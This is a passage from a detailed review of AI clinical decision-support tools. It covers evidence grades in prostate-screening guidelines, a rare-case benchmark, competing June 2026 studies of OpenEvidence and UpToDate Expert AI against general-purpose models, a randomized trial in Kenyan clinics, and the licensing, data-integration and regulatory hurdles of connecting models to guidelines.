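| Basis for the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| High-certainty evidence | 3 |
| Moderate-certainty evidence | 9 |
| Low- or very low-certainty evidence | 12 |
| "Clinical principle": clinicians widely agree, with or without evidence | 6 |
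| Expert opinion | 5 |

So about two thirds have weak evidence or no evidence grade. One guideline can't represent all of medicine, but the proportion isn't surprising, since Cochrane reviewers gave a low or very low rating to more than half of the evidence they graded.

A recommendation without a grade can still have data behind it. The American panel advises repeating a newly raised PSA before doing anything else. It labels this advice expert opinion, yet it cites evidence that 25% to 40% of such results return to normal. A model would be wrong to tell a doctor that there was no evidence for this step.

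Nine of the 35 recommendations are purely conditional. Following one of these means presenting the choice, so a model that tells every man of 47 to have a PSA test isn't following the guideline, even though the panel allows the test.

Patients with several diseases present a different problem, because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. The PSA guidelines deal with other illnesses mainly through life expectancy. The American panel cites a modeling study that found about the same balance of benefit and harm from screening people in average health until 74, those with moderate other illnesses until 72, and those with severe ones until 66. The EAU notes that no simple tool can estimate an individual's life expectancy and that other illnesses matter at least as much as age. Software can make mistakes when it treats such an estimate as exact, as when a fixed rule in Tung and colleagues'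 tool wrongly excluded a 72-year-old at high risk of prostate cancer.

Combining treatments is harder. Suppose a man has severe pneumonia and poorly controlled diabetes. The pneumonia panel suggests corticosteroids, but less strongly for patients with uncontrolled diabetes, because the drugs raise blood sugar. A search for "corticosteroids in severe pneumonia" may return the suggestion without this caveat. A diabetes guideline could help with his blood sugar but may not mention pneumonia. The system would have to search separately for each disease and each proposed drug, then check the results against one another. The answer should make clear that no panel considered the combination, even if every part of the plan came from a guideline.

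### Cases that no guideline covers

For rare problems, doctors sometimes rely on case reports, in which a medical team describes what happened to one patient. *When Cases Get Rare*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with ten American physicians about this practice. The surgeons, oncologists and internists among them often used case reports, while the specialists in emergency medicine and infectious diseases rarely did.

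The researchers then built a test, OGCaReBench, from 53,617 open-access reports. They selected reports published after 2022 that few other articles had cited, assuming those cases were still rare, and sampled 1,500 at random. GPT-5.2 turned each report into a question that gave the patient's history, explained why standard care wasn't possible, and asked for the next step. Claude 4 Opus changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses so that the question no longer closely matched the report. Eight physicians rated the results, and the researchers kept the 639 questions judged realistic and correctly answered.

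From memory, GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly, and the best of three specialized medical models answered 42%. When it could search the case reports, GPT-5.2 answered about 82% correctly. Most of the 15 search methods tested ranked the right report first less than half the time.

The models still made many errors when given the correct report. In more than 40% of the errors by four strong general models, the model did a different task from the one it was asked to do. Typically, it recommended several treatments at once or added later steps that the report didn't include. In other errors, the model left out a required condition, as models also do with guidelines.

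The 82% is probably higher than a doctor with a rare case could expect. The corpus always contained the report from which the question came, but a real patient may not closely match any published case. The answer graded as correct was also what one team did for one patient. Teams are more likely to publish a treatment that worked, and a case report can't show whether another treatment would have worked better, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions and graded the answers, including its own, though physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 grades they checked.

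Case reports are useful once a system has established that no guideline applies. But a failed search can look like a gap in the guidelines, and failed searches caused most of the wrong answers in the stroke study. A system should therefore distinguish "no recommendation found" from "the guideline excludes this patient", search again before turning to case reports, and label any it uses as case reports.

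### Who should decide to depart from the guideline?

One position is that a system should report what the guideline recommends and leave any departure to the clinician. A doctor can check the report against the source and knows things about the patient that the model doesn't. Models also often make mistakes when applying guidelines. In Zeng and colleagues' test, even GPT-5.6 Sol often left out part of a guideline change. If such a model were also allowed to depart from the guideline, a doctor would often struggle to tell whether it had made a considered exception or left out a condition by mistake.

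The opposing position is that good care requires individual judgment, and a tool that only repeats recommendations doesn't help the doctor with the hardest part. The EAU gives this some support by warning that following its recommendations "will not necessarily result in the best outcome" and that they are not mandates. However, it assigns the judgment to clinical expertise, so its warning doesn't imply that a model should make that judgment.

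The positions differ less than they seem to when a recommendation is weak, because the panel has already asked for individual judgment. Suppose the 60-year-old man with a PSA of 1.5 had a father who died of prostate cancer at 58. The European rule sets intervals by PSA level alone, so read literally it would still let him wait eight years. The American panel allows more frequent testing for people with a strong family history such as his.

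Under the first position, an answer would have to disclose:

- both intervals, with the issuing body, the strength of each recommendation and the date of the evidence search
- which of the man's details meet each panel's conditions and which the recommendation doesn't consider, here his father's death
- any missing fact that could change which recommendation applies

It would then stop and let the doctor choose. Under the second position, the answer would include all of this and then suggest, say, a test in two years. It would have to state that this is much sooner than the European maximum interval, give his father's death as the reason, and describe the evidence that family history matters. It would also have to state that neither panel sets an exact interval for a man like him, so the two years are the model's own suggestion.

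The disagreement is sharper for strong recommendations, such as the European advice to stop testing men with less than 15 years to live. For these, the first position is the safer default for now, because researchers have mostly measured how often models depart from guidelines, as CPGBench does, not whether those departures were justified.

Hospitals face the same difficulty in judging doctors. *When Cases Get Rare* cites older American and Australian studies in which patients received only 55% to 57% of recommended care. The rest includes both good decisions to depart from the guidelines and oversights. If doctors and models gave a written reason for every departure, a reviewer could begin to separate the good decisions from the oversights.

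## How do the clinical AI tools that doctors already use compare with general-purpose models?

Most of the systems described so far come from research groups that published how they work. Many doctors instead use commercial products, whose makers reveal much less. Two of the most widely used in the United States are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In June 2026, two studies compared such tools with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions.

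### What the two products search

OpenEvidence's content partners include the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA, the NCCN and the Cochrane Library (MedBound Times, *OpenEvidence Milestone*), so the tool can draw on cancer guidelines and systematic reviews as well as single articles. It is free for licensed US clinicians, and drug and device companies fund it through advertising (Boing Boing, *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, 2026). In December 2026 the company began offering hospitals free integration with their patient records (Hughes, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, 2026).

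UpToDate Expert AI searches a single source, the clinical reference work UpToDate. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2025), announced it in September 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, 7,600 expert clinicians develop and review UpToDate's content, and the AI version cannot access the wider web. The company says this eliminates the chance of hallucination. That is doubtful, since the models in Vollmer and colleagues' study occasionally hallucinated even when given a single guideline. UpToDate is also its contributors' account of the evidence, so an answer could match it perfectly and still differ from a medical society's guideline.

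Both products are closed, so outside researchers can't see the instructions behind the answers or how the search chooses between, say, a guideline and a recent trial.

The best figures on use come from a JAMA study of OpenEvidence, which Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarizes. The number of clinicians using it each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of their questions, 51.9% were about clinical decisions and only 13.9% about diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, which is what guidelines mostly cover. Three of the JAMA study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

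The only adoption figure for UpToDate Expert AI comes from its maker, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which reports that about 2,500 US hospitals and health systems have adopted it, more than 90% of its US institutional customers. The figure doesn't measure how many doctors use the tool or how often.

Research on the quality of these tools' answers has lagged. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only eleven peer-reviewed evaluations of OpenEvidence up to January 2026.

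### A test that general-purpose models won

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) tested both products against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 questions. The questions came from MedQA, a public set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, OpenAI's public collection of health conversations with marking criteria. The general-purpose models scored higher than the clinical tools.

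Nature Medicine published a heavily revised version on June 12, 2026, as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and released the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. No physician had graded any of the answers, and the models might have seen both question sets in training. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but used programming interfaces for the general-purpose models, a difference that can change the length and format of an answer.

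The researchers responded by testing newer models, replacing the single grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies, and adding a private test of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York health system, had typed into its in-house version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer without knowing which system had written it.

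| System | Average rating (1 to 4) | Questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1 to 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1 to 3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 |

The scores fell into two groups, with no significant differences within either. One group contained the three general-purpose models, and the other contained two products built for doctors and the free summary that Google shows above its search results. All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Their agreement on individual answers was only slightly better than chance, though their ratings were usually within one point of each other.

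The groups differed by 0.25 to 0.45 points on a four-point scale, and the gap may have little to do with medical knowledge. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity (2.84). Vishwanath and colleagues interpret this as "suggesting its weakness was communication, not knowledge." In notes on low-scoring answers, raters complained most often about incomplete content and missing safety-critical information. OpenEvidence received a disproportionate share of the complaints about disorganized answers.

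The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations, but 100 questions are too few to detect a difference in rare errors.

UpToDate's refusals may be appropriate, since a tool limited to one reference work should decline when that work doesn't cover the subject. But a doctor who gets no answer to one question in five may well turn to a system with fewer limits.

In the second round of review, the same reviewer still found it somewhat circular to have such models grade one another and asked the researchers to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence. They agreed, but refused a request to match the length and format of the answers, arguing that doctors encounter those differences in practice.

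### A test that OpenEvidence won

Later in June, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. It did not test UpToDate. The 620 questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence in a single week, and a model reworded each one slightly to protect privacy. The graders, 149 practicing physicians in 36 states, judged questions from their own specialties. They saw two identically formatted answers at a time, without the systems' names, and on each of five measures chose the better one or called them equal. About two thirds saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations.

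The main result is the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, graders found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a difference of about 30 points. In the remaining 40% they saw no difference. Averaged over its three rivals, OpenEvidence had these win differences:

| Measure | Text only | With citations | Graders without an OpenEvidence account | HealthBench questions |
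|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | 22.6 | 14.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 | 28.7 | 24.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 | 27.6 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 30.6 | 18.8 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 | 33.7 | 25.3 |

All of these are statistically significant. None of the other systems had a positive result on all five measures, and GPT-5.5 came last on all five in the text-only comparison. Its answers were shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and graders tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter.

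The lead on accuracy is less impressive than it looks. It shrank to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only the comparisons in which a grader found one answer "much better". Physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and rate them on five measures. That left almost no time to open a source, so the accuracy ratings mostly reflect which answer sounded right to a specialist. Graders who saw no citations also had to judge which answer's sources were more authoritative, based only on how the text described them.

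OpenEvidence's part in the study is a bigger concern. The company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favored it more strongly on accuracy than the others did (33.8 points against 22.6). However, none of the researchers work for the company, the statistician fixed the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which, and anyone can download the questions, answers and ratings. Doctors without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, which is the best evidence that familiarity doesn't explain the whole result.

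### Why the two studies disagree

Each study drew its real questions from users of a product on one side of the comparison, and doctors probably don't ask the two kinds of tool the same things. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Boston research center and took no part in the NYU study, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each set of questions would suit the tool it came from.

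The questions can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench and got opposite results. In Vishwanath and colleagues' study, language models marked the HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, and the general-purpose models won. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians compared the answers in pairs, and OpenEvidence won, though by a smaller margin than on its own users' questions. Either the grading method matters or the systems had changed between the studies. Vishwanath and colleagues last typed questions into OpenEvidence's website in February 2026. Feng and colleagues used its programming interface in June, to avoid formatting errors and cut-off text, and displayed every answer in the same layout. That could have hidden the lack of clarity for which OpenEvidence lost points in the first study.

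Feng and colleagues also point out that the first study had 12 graders, all from one institution, who were not known to have been matched to questions by specialty.

The companies were much harsher. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked Nature Medicine to retract the paper and apologize. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, replied that his team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the institution require. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody else could reproduce the study, and that there was no rigorous standard for a correct answer. This is a fair criticism, since the researchers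 released their marking scheme and sample questions but not the full set. But Feng and colleagues had no reference answers either.

OpenEvidence also objected to the use of MedQA because general-purpose models may have trained on it. In September, the company announced that one of its own models had achieved a perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). It launched three new models for clinicians at the same time, so doctors may no longer be using the versions described in the two June studies.

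Feng and colleagues had the better graders and released their data, while Vishwanath and colleagues kept the companies out of their data collection. Neither study is strong enough to outweigh the other. The systems probably perform similarly enough that the choice of questions, layout and graders can reverse their ranking.

Both studies gave the general-purpose models web search, and so compared retrieval from selected sources with retrieval from the open web, rather than with answers from memory. Neither tested a general-purpose model connected to a library of guidelines, which a hospital might build for itself.

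More importantly, neither study scored adherence to guidelines. Feng and colleagues' sample rating screen shows two answers to a question about which blood tests a patient needs every year after weight-loss surgery. Both cite the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery. In one, the society advises tests every 3 months in the first year, every 6 months in the second and yearly after that. In the other, it advises tests every 3 to 6 months in the first year and yearly after that. A patient 15 months after surgery would be tested every 6 months under the first schedule but yearly under the second. The graders recorded which answer they preferred, but that doesn't show which one reports the guideline correctly.

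Feng and colleagues published the answers, so someone could regrade them against the guidelines that apply. The Chinese benchmark of clinical reasoning described earlier included OpenEvidence, but it relied mainly on Chinese guidelines, so its results are weak evidence of how the product handles American ones.

### Automated judges against specialists

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same pairs of answers that the physicians graded, with the names hidden. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but disagreed about the rest of the order. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility.

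The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each judge's ranking agreed with the physicians'. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the measures, it was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. The four systems make six pairs, and on average Gemini ordered roughly 73% of them as the physicians did, Claude 63% and GPT-5.5 40%. Combining the three judges didn't help (−0.067, or about 47%). The judges were also overconfident, reporting larger gaps between systems than the physicians did.

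With only four systems, a single swapped pair changes tau by a third, so the exact figures are rough. The result is still a reason for caution about the many studies in which one model grades others. Automated judges seem more dependable when they compare answers with a fixed key, as in Vollmer and colleagues' study, than when they grade without one, as in Feng and colleagues' study.

### A randomized trial in Kenyan clinics

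Neither June study involved patients. The best evidence from patient care comes from Penda Health, whose first study of its AI assistant, mentioned earlier, found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomized trial at 16 of Penda's clinics that tested whether patients also did better. Nature Medicine published it on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

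Researchers randomized 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own, to work with or without an AI assistant, and 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, read the notes during the visit and raised an alert if something looked wrong. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the assistant checked the notes against national guidelines.

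The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the assistant group and 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because only 196 patients had a treatment failure. The researchers found no sign that the assistant caused harm.

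Experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they approved of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the assistant. If the assistant prompted clinicians to write more, that could explain part of the improvement without any change in care.

The measures closest to guideline adherence didn't improve. With the assistant, clinicians made the correct antibiotic decision, which could be to prescribe none, for 42% of feverish patients, compared with 46% without it. Malaria prescribing and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition were also similar in the two groups. Clinicians with the assistant identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). Some of these comparisons involve few patients, so they don't rule out an effect, but they suggest that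 better-looking records are weak evidence that a clinician followed a guideline.

Individual patients can still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who caught an infant's heart murmur that she says she would normally have missed. She credits the assistant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases are too rare to noticeably change an average over thousands of visits, most of them for minor infections.

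Like the first Penda study, the trial can't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the model. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

### Do clinicians follow the advice?

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Since they had rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse, at least 634 of those decisions involved good advice.

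That may help to explain why patients did no better. An assistant can't improve treatment if clinicians set aside most of what it recommends.

The risk with OpenEvidence could instead be that doctors accept its answers too readily, because they asked for them, whereas Penda's assistant interrupted clinicians who hadn't asked for help. Doctors may also be less able to check OpenEvidence's answers. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the JAMA study, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency physicians having the highest share. Doctors within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers.

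Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for Swiss doctors, argues that this risk is higher when doctors ask questions outside their specialty. It also relays a warning from the editorial published with the JAMA study that a citation doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. If an answer about corticosteroids for severe pneumonia left out the influenza exception, a lung specialist might notice, but a surgeon probably wouldn't.

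The JAMA study recorded doctors' questions but not what they did next, so it can't show how often this happens. Not all such errors are dangerous. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool leaned toward caution when advising how urgently patients need care. Overcautious advice has drawbacks too. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general-purpose models, also said it would be "a huge waste of resources" to follow its every recommendation for every patient.

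## What does it take to bring authoritative sources into a working clinical system?

To connect a general-purpose model to its own library of guidelines, a hospital would need permission to use the guidelines, a searchable copy of their text, a way to keep that text current, and access to patient records. It would also need to know whether the law treats the result as a medical device and who is responsible when it gives bad advice. Most research so far has avoided these problems by testing systems on prepared questions.

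### Permission to use the text

Under its UK Open Content Licence, NICE lets anyone in the United Kingdom reuse most of its guidance free of charge, even in commercial products, but the license doesn't cover AI. For AI, NICE requires written permission and a signed agreement, and charges a fee for use outside the UK. Developers can also apply for its syndication service, which sends guidance directly to their software. NICE offers a three-month license for testing, a 12-month license for pilots and a four-year license for live products. Before granting permission, it considers each applicant's business model and how well the project fits its own aims.

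NICE can't license everything on its website, because other organizations own the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard reference on drugs and doses, and the Clinical Knowledge Summaries, short guidance for primary care. AutoMedica makes SmartGuideline, a tool that answers doctors' questions from NICE guidance. The company tested it in the AI Airlock, a program in which the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works with developers to try out new kinds of AI product. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes an early version that had only NICE guidelines, although many of the test questions were about prescribing and side effects. Its performance improved significantly after AutoMedica got a separate license and added part of the BNF.

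NCCN is stricter. The 2025 text of its *End User License Agreement* lets clinicians read the guidelines to help them treat patients, but prohibits anyone from using them as input to an AI system without a separate written agreement. Read literally, the terms prohibit a doctor from pasting a page of the lung cancer guideline into ChatGPT. Pkg Stats' *nccn-mcp-server* describes an unofficial online tool that lets AI systems read NCCN's PDFs, and includes a warning about the same restriction.

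OpenEvidence obtained an agreement with NCCN, and its answers will link to NCCN's source documents, according to The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform*. OpenEvidence's other partners include the American Diabetes Association and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

Licenses therefore affect which guidelines a tool can search, and a doctor may not know which ones are missing. For example, if a tool could index only the press release about the pneumonia guideline, its answers would lack the influenza exception, and better search software couldn't fix that. A tool could reduce this risk by listing the guidelines it covers and warning the doctor when it has only a secondary account of one.

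License terms can also affect how an answer looks. NICE's open license requires developers to reproduce recommendations as published and not to place them next to advertising. NICE may set different terms for AI, but if it kept these two, a system would have to print each recommendation word for word and keep the model's explanation separate. That would be good design anyway, because Zeng and colleagues found that models tend to lose qualifiers when they restate a recommendation. A product funded by advertising, such as OpenEvidence, would also have to keep its advertisements away from NICE's text.

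### From PDFs to a direct connection

Permission to use a guideline doesn't guarantee a usable format. In late 2024, NCCN's *Developer API* offered structured data only for products derived from the guidelines, such as its list of recommended cancer drugs and its chemotherapy templates. Developers could license the guidelines themselves only as PDFs, so they had to reconstruct the flowcharts. NCCN later launched an interactive version, the Guidelines Navigator, and planned to move all 88 guidelines out of PDF and add AI search, according to The ASCO Post's *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Launches NCCN Guidelines Navigator*.

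On December 1, 2026, NCCN released a chat tool that answers only from its guidelines. Each answer links to the exact flowchart box, or node, it came from, and NCCN staff check the underlying data. The release also includes a connector for outside AI systems, based on the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard that lets a model request information from another service while working on an answer.

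The link to the node is more useful than an ordinary citation. A doctor who follows it can see the questions that lead to that node and check whether the patient meets each condition. With a PDF, the doctor has to find the right page and trace the arrows.

Limiting the chat to the guidelines should reduce invented advice, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right branch. In the MedGUIDE test, GPT-4.1 got more than one question in five wrong even with the correct NCCN tree in its prompt. The limit also prevents the chat from helping with anything the guidelines leave out.

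A connector lets a hospital's own assistant query the publisher instead of keeping a copy of the guidelines, so when NCCN corrects an error, every connected system can get the correction at once. However, the assistant stops working properly if NCCN's service is down, and its requests could carry patient details outside the hospital unless the software removes them. NCCN's staff check the data the connector supplies, but a different company's model writes the final answer and could drop an exception even after retrieving the correct node.

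Developers who use NICE's structured text still have to build the search, and some other bodies offer only a PDF. A hospital that wants guidelines from many bodies will probably have to combine methods such as connectors, data feeds and hand-checked PDFs.

### Keeping the index current

A guideline can change at any time, so the system has to detect changes. NCCN sends users of its data service notices called Flash Updates, but each licensee decides when to fetch the new data. The user agreement for NCCN's website warns that these notices may not include every change and that NCCN has no duty to tell users about updates. A developer who relies only on notices could miss a change. Fetching the text on a schedule and comparing it with the stored copy is safer. Under NCCN's *Embargo Policy*, some licensees can get changes before publication so that their tools can be up to date on the day the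 new version appears.

When a recommendation changes, the old one has to be removed from the search index, since models mostly follow the text they receive, even when it is outdated. Anything made from the old text, such as summaries, saved answers and program code, has to be removed too. A hospital could replace the pneumonia guideline and still run a rule coded from the 2019 edition.

The hospital should nevertheless keep the old text in a separate archive. Suppose a doctor asked in June 2025 about corticosteroids for severe pneumonia and was told that the American Thoracic Society advised against routine use. That was correct until July. The answer would look like a mistake to a reviewer in September unless the system had recorded which edition it used.

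A useful record would include:

- the issuing body, the edition and the exact recommendation, with its remarks and grades
- the date on which the system last checked the publisher's copy
- the patient details that the system used
- the version of the model that wrote the answer

NICE's open license requires an attribution with the year and title, and products meant to last must also make clear that the information was accurate when the product was issued. For a system that refreshes its index every night, the date of the last check would be more informative. Some publishers can help establish what a guideline used to say. NCCN, for example, provides superseded versions of its guidelines on request for legal and other purposes.

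### Connecting a guideline to the patient's record

A doctor who has to type in every relevant detail will leave some out. Most hospitals hold many of these details electronically, but their record systems store them in different ways. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from HL7, solves part of this problem by dividing a record into units called resources, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a test result with its value, unit and date. A related standard, SMART on FHIR, lets an outside application log in securely and request those resources from any record system that follows the standard.

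Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2025) used these standards in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* to connect records to a guideline that combines advice for older people who have mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment along with other diseases. Teams in earlier projects had turned guidelines into software by hand, often taking three to six months for analysis and another three to six for development and testing. Kabak and colleagues wanted to see whether retrieval could shorten this process.

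Their system works as follows:

1. The application logs in and collects the patient's recent diagnoses, medications and observations.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turns this data into a short written summary.
3. The software combines the summary with the doctor's question and finds the four guideline passages closest in meaning.
4. The same model writes an answer from the summary and the passages.

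Everything can run on a hospital's own server, so patient data never has to leave the building.

Physicians wrote 70 questions with reference answers on dementia, high blood pressure, the lung disease COPD and sarcopenia (age-related muscle loss). An automated judge scored answers from the system and from the base model, Llama 3.1 8B without the guideline, on a scale of 1 to 5. Three geriatricians also rated the system's answers on the same scale.

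| Subject | Base model, automated judge | System, automated judge | System, physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 3.17 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| COPD | 4.08 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| High blood pressure | 3.35 | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| Sarcopenia | 3.91 | 4.36 | 4.36 |

The system beat the base model on every subject, as other studies of small models would lead us to expect. The physicians' scores are harder to trust. In three of the four subjects, their average matches the automated judge's to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the ratings were separate. The geriatricians also co-authored the study. They marked 12% of the answers as lacking specific advice a doctor could act on.

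We also learn little from the test about the connection to patient records, the new part of the system. The cases were fictional, and a question such as what to prescribe first for "a patient with diabetes and hypertension" already contains the details needed. A fairer test would put those details in a realistic record, among years of irrelevant entries, and check whether the system found them.

Converting the data to prose is a weak point in the design. FHIR stores a breathing rate of 32 as a number with a unit and a date, which ordinary software can compare with the pneumonia panel's cutoff of 30. A small model's summary of the record may change that number to "breathing fast" or omit it. The list of collected data also omits allergies, which FHIR stores separately. A better design might pass exact values to code and use the language model only for doctors' free-text notes, much as MedDEx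 does with its form.

If a record lacks a test result, such as one for influenza, the patient may never have had the test, or another hospital may have done it, so the system has to prompt the user to find out.

Kabak and colleagues had not yet added links from each answer to the relevant part of the guideline. Without these links, a doctor can't easily check whether the advice suits the patient.

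Commercial products now make similar connections on a much larger scale. In November 2026, Mayo Clinic Platform, the health technology arm of the American hospital group, launched a tool that brings together a patient's medical information and relevant evidence during a visit. Vaidya and Hughes (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*, report that it covers more than 35 specialties and draws on Mayo's own medical knowledge base. Its answers therefore reflect Mayo's view of good care, which may differ from a medical society's guideline.

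OpenEvidence says that its free integration works with any certified US record system. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that six months after doctors at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, got the integration, more than 60% of their queries used information from the record. This figure, which comes from the company, shows that doctors use the feature, but not whether the system picked out the right facts or whether its advice became more accurate.

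### Local rules, other languages and places with few guidelines

A national guideline may recommend a drug that a hospital doesn't stock. Hospitals keep a formulary, a list of the drugs they supply, and many have their own protocols, for example for antibiotics. While developing SmartGuideline, AutoMedica consulted 30 health professionals in London, who said that a truly useful tool would have to include local guidance. General practitioners in training who later tried it suggested that answers should show whether advice was national or local. This matters most when the two disagree. The answer should then show both recommendations, and the hospital, not the model, should decide which takes priority.

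OpenEvidence's hospital version can include an institution's own pathways and protocols. Researchers have tested such material much less often than public documents. Yang and colleagues could identify the data source for 229 medical RAG studies, and only 45 of those used any private data.

Language is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues found that most studies search by meaning, using models trained mainly on English text. These models may retrieve the wrong passage when the guideline or the patient's notes are in another language. Translating a guideline into English first would help the search, but it could introduce errors into doses or exceptions and would need the publisher's permission. NICE's open license, for example, permits translation only for use in the UK.

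Some countries have few guidelines of their own, and a foreign guideline may call for equipment or drugs that a clinic lacks. Alongside its full guidelines, NCCN publishes a version with separate treatment pathways for basic, limited and enhanced resources. It has worked with the African Cancer Coalition and the American Cancer Society on editions for sub-Saharan Africa, and with a Saudi health authority on editions for the Middle East and North Africa, as The ASCO Post's *NCCN 2026 Annual Conference Prepares Cancer Care Providers Worldwide* (2026) describes.

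In these editions, the pathways for a basic and a fully equipped hospital name the same cancer and many of the same drugs, so a search by meaning can't reliably tell them apart. The developer has to label each passage with its intended setting and filter by that label before the search. Few researchers have studied this problem. Only six of the 251 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed focused on places with few resources.

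### When the software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
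- It supports a professional's decision about a patient's care.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the hardest for a language model to meet because nobody can inspect exactly how the model arrived at its answer. But a guideline tool can show the recommendation in its original wording, the patient's details that meet each of the recommendation's criteria, and any details that are missing. A doctor could then reach the same conclusion without trusting the model. This is much harder if the tool gives only fluent advice and a list of references.

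People can reasonably disagree about how much the condition protects patients. It concerns what a doctor can review, but busy doctors may not open the sources, and nobody can review a passage the search missed.

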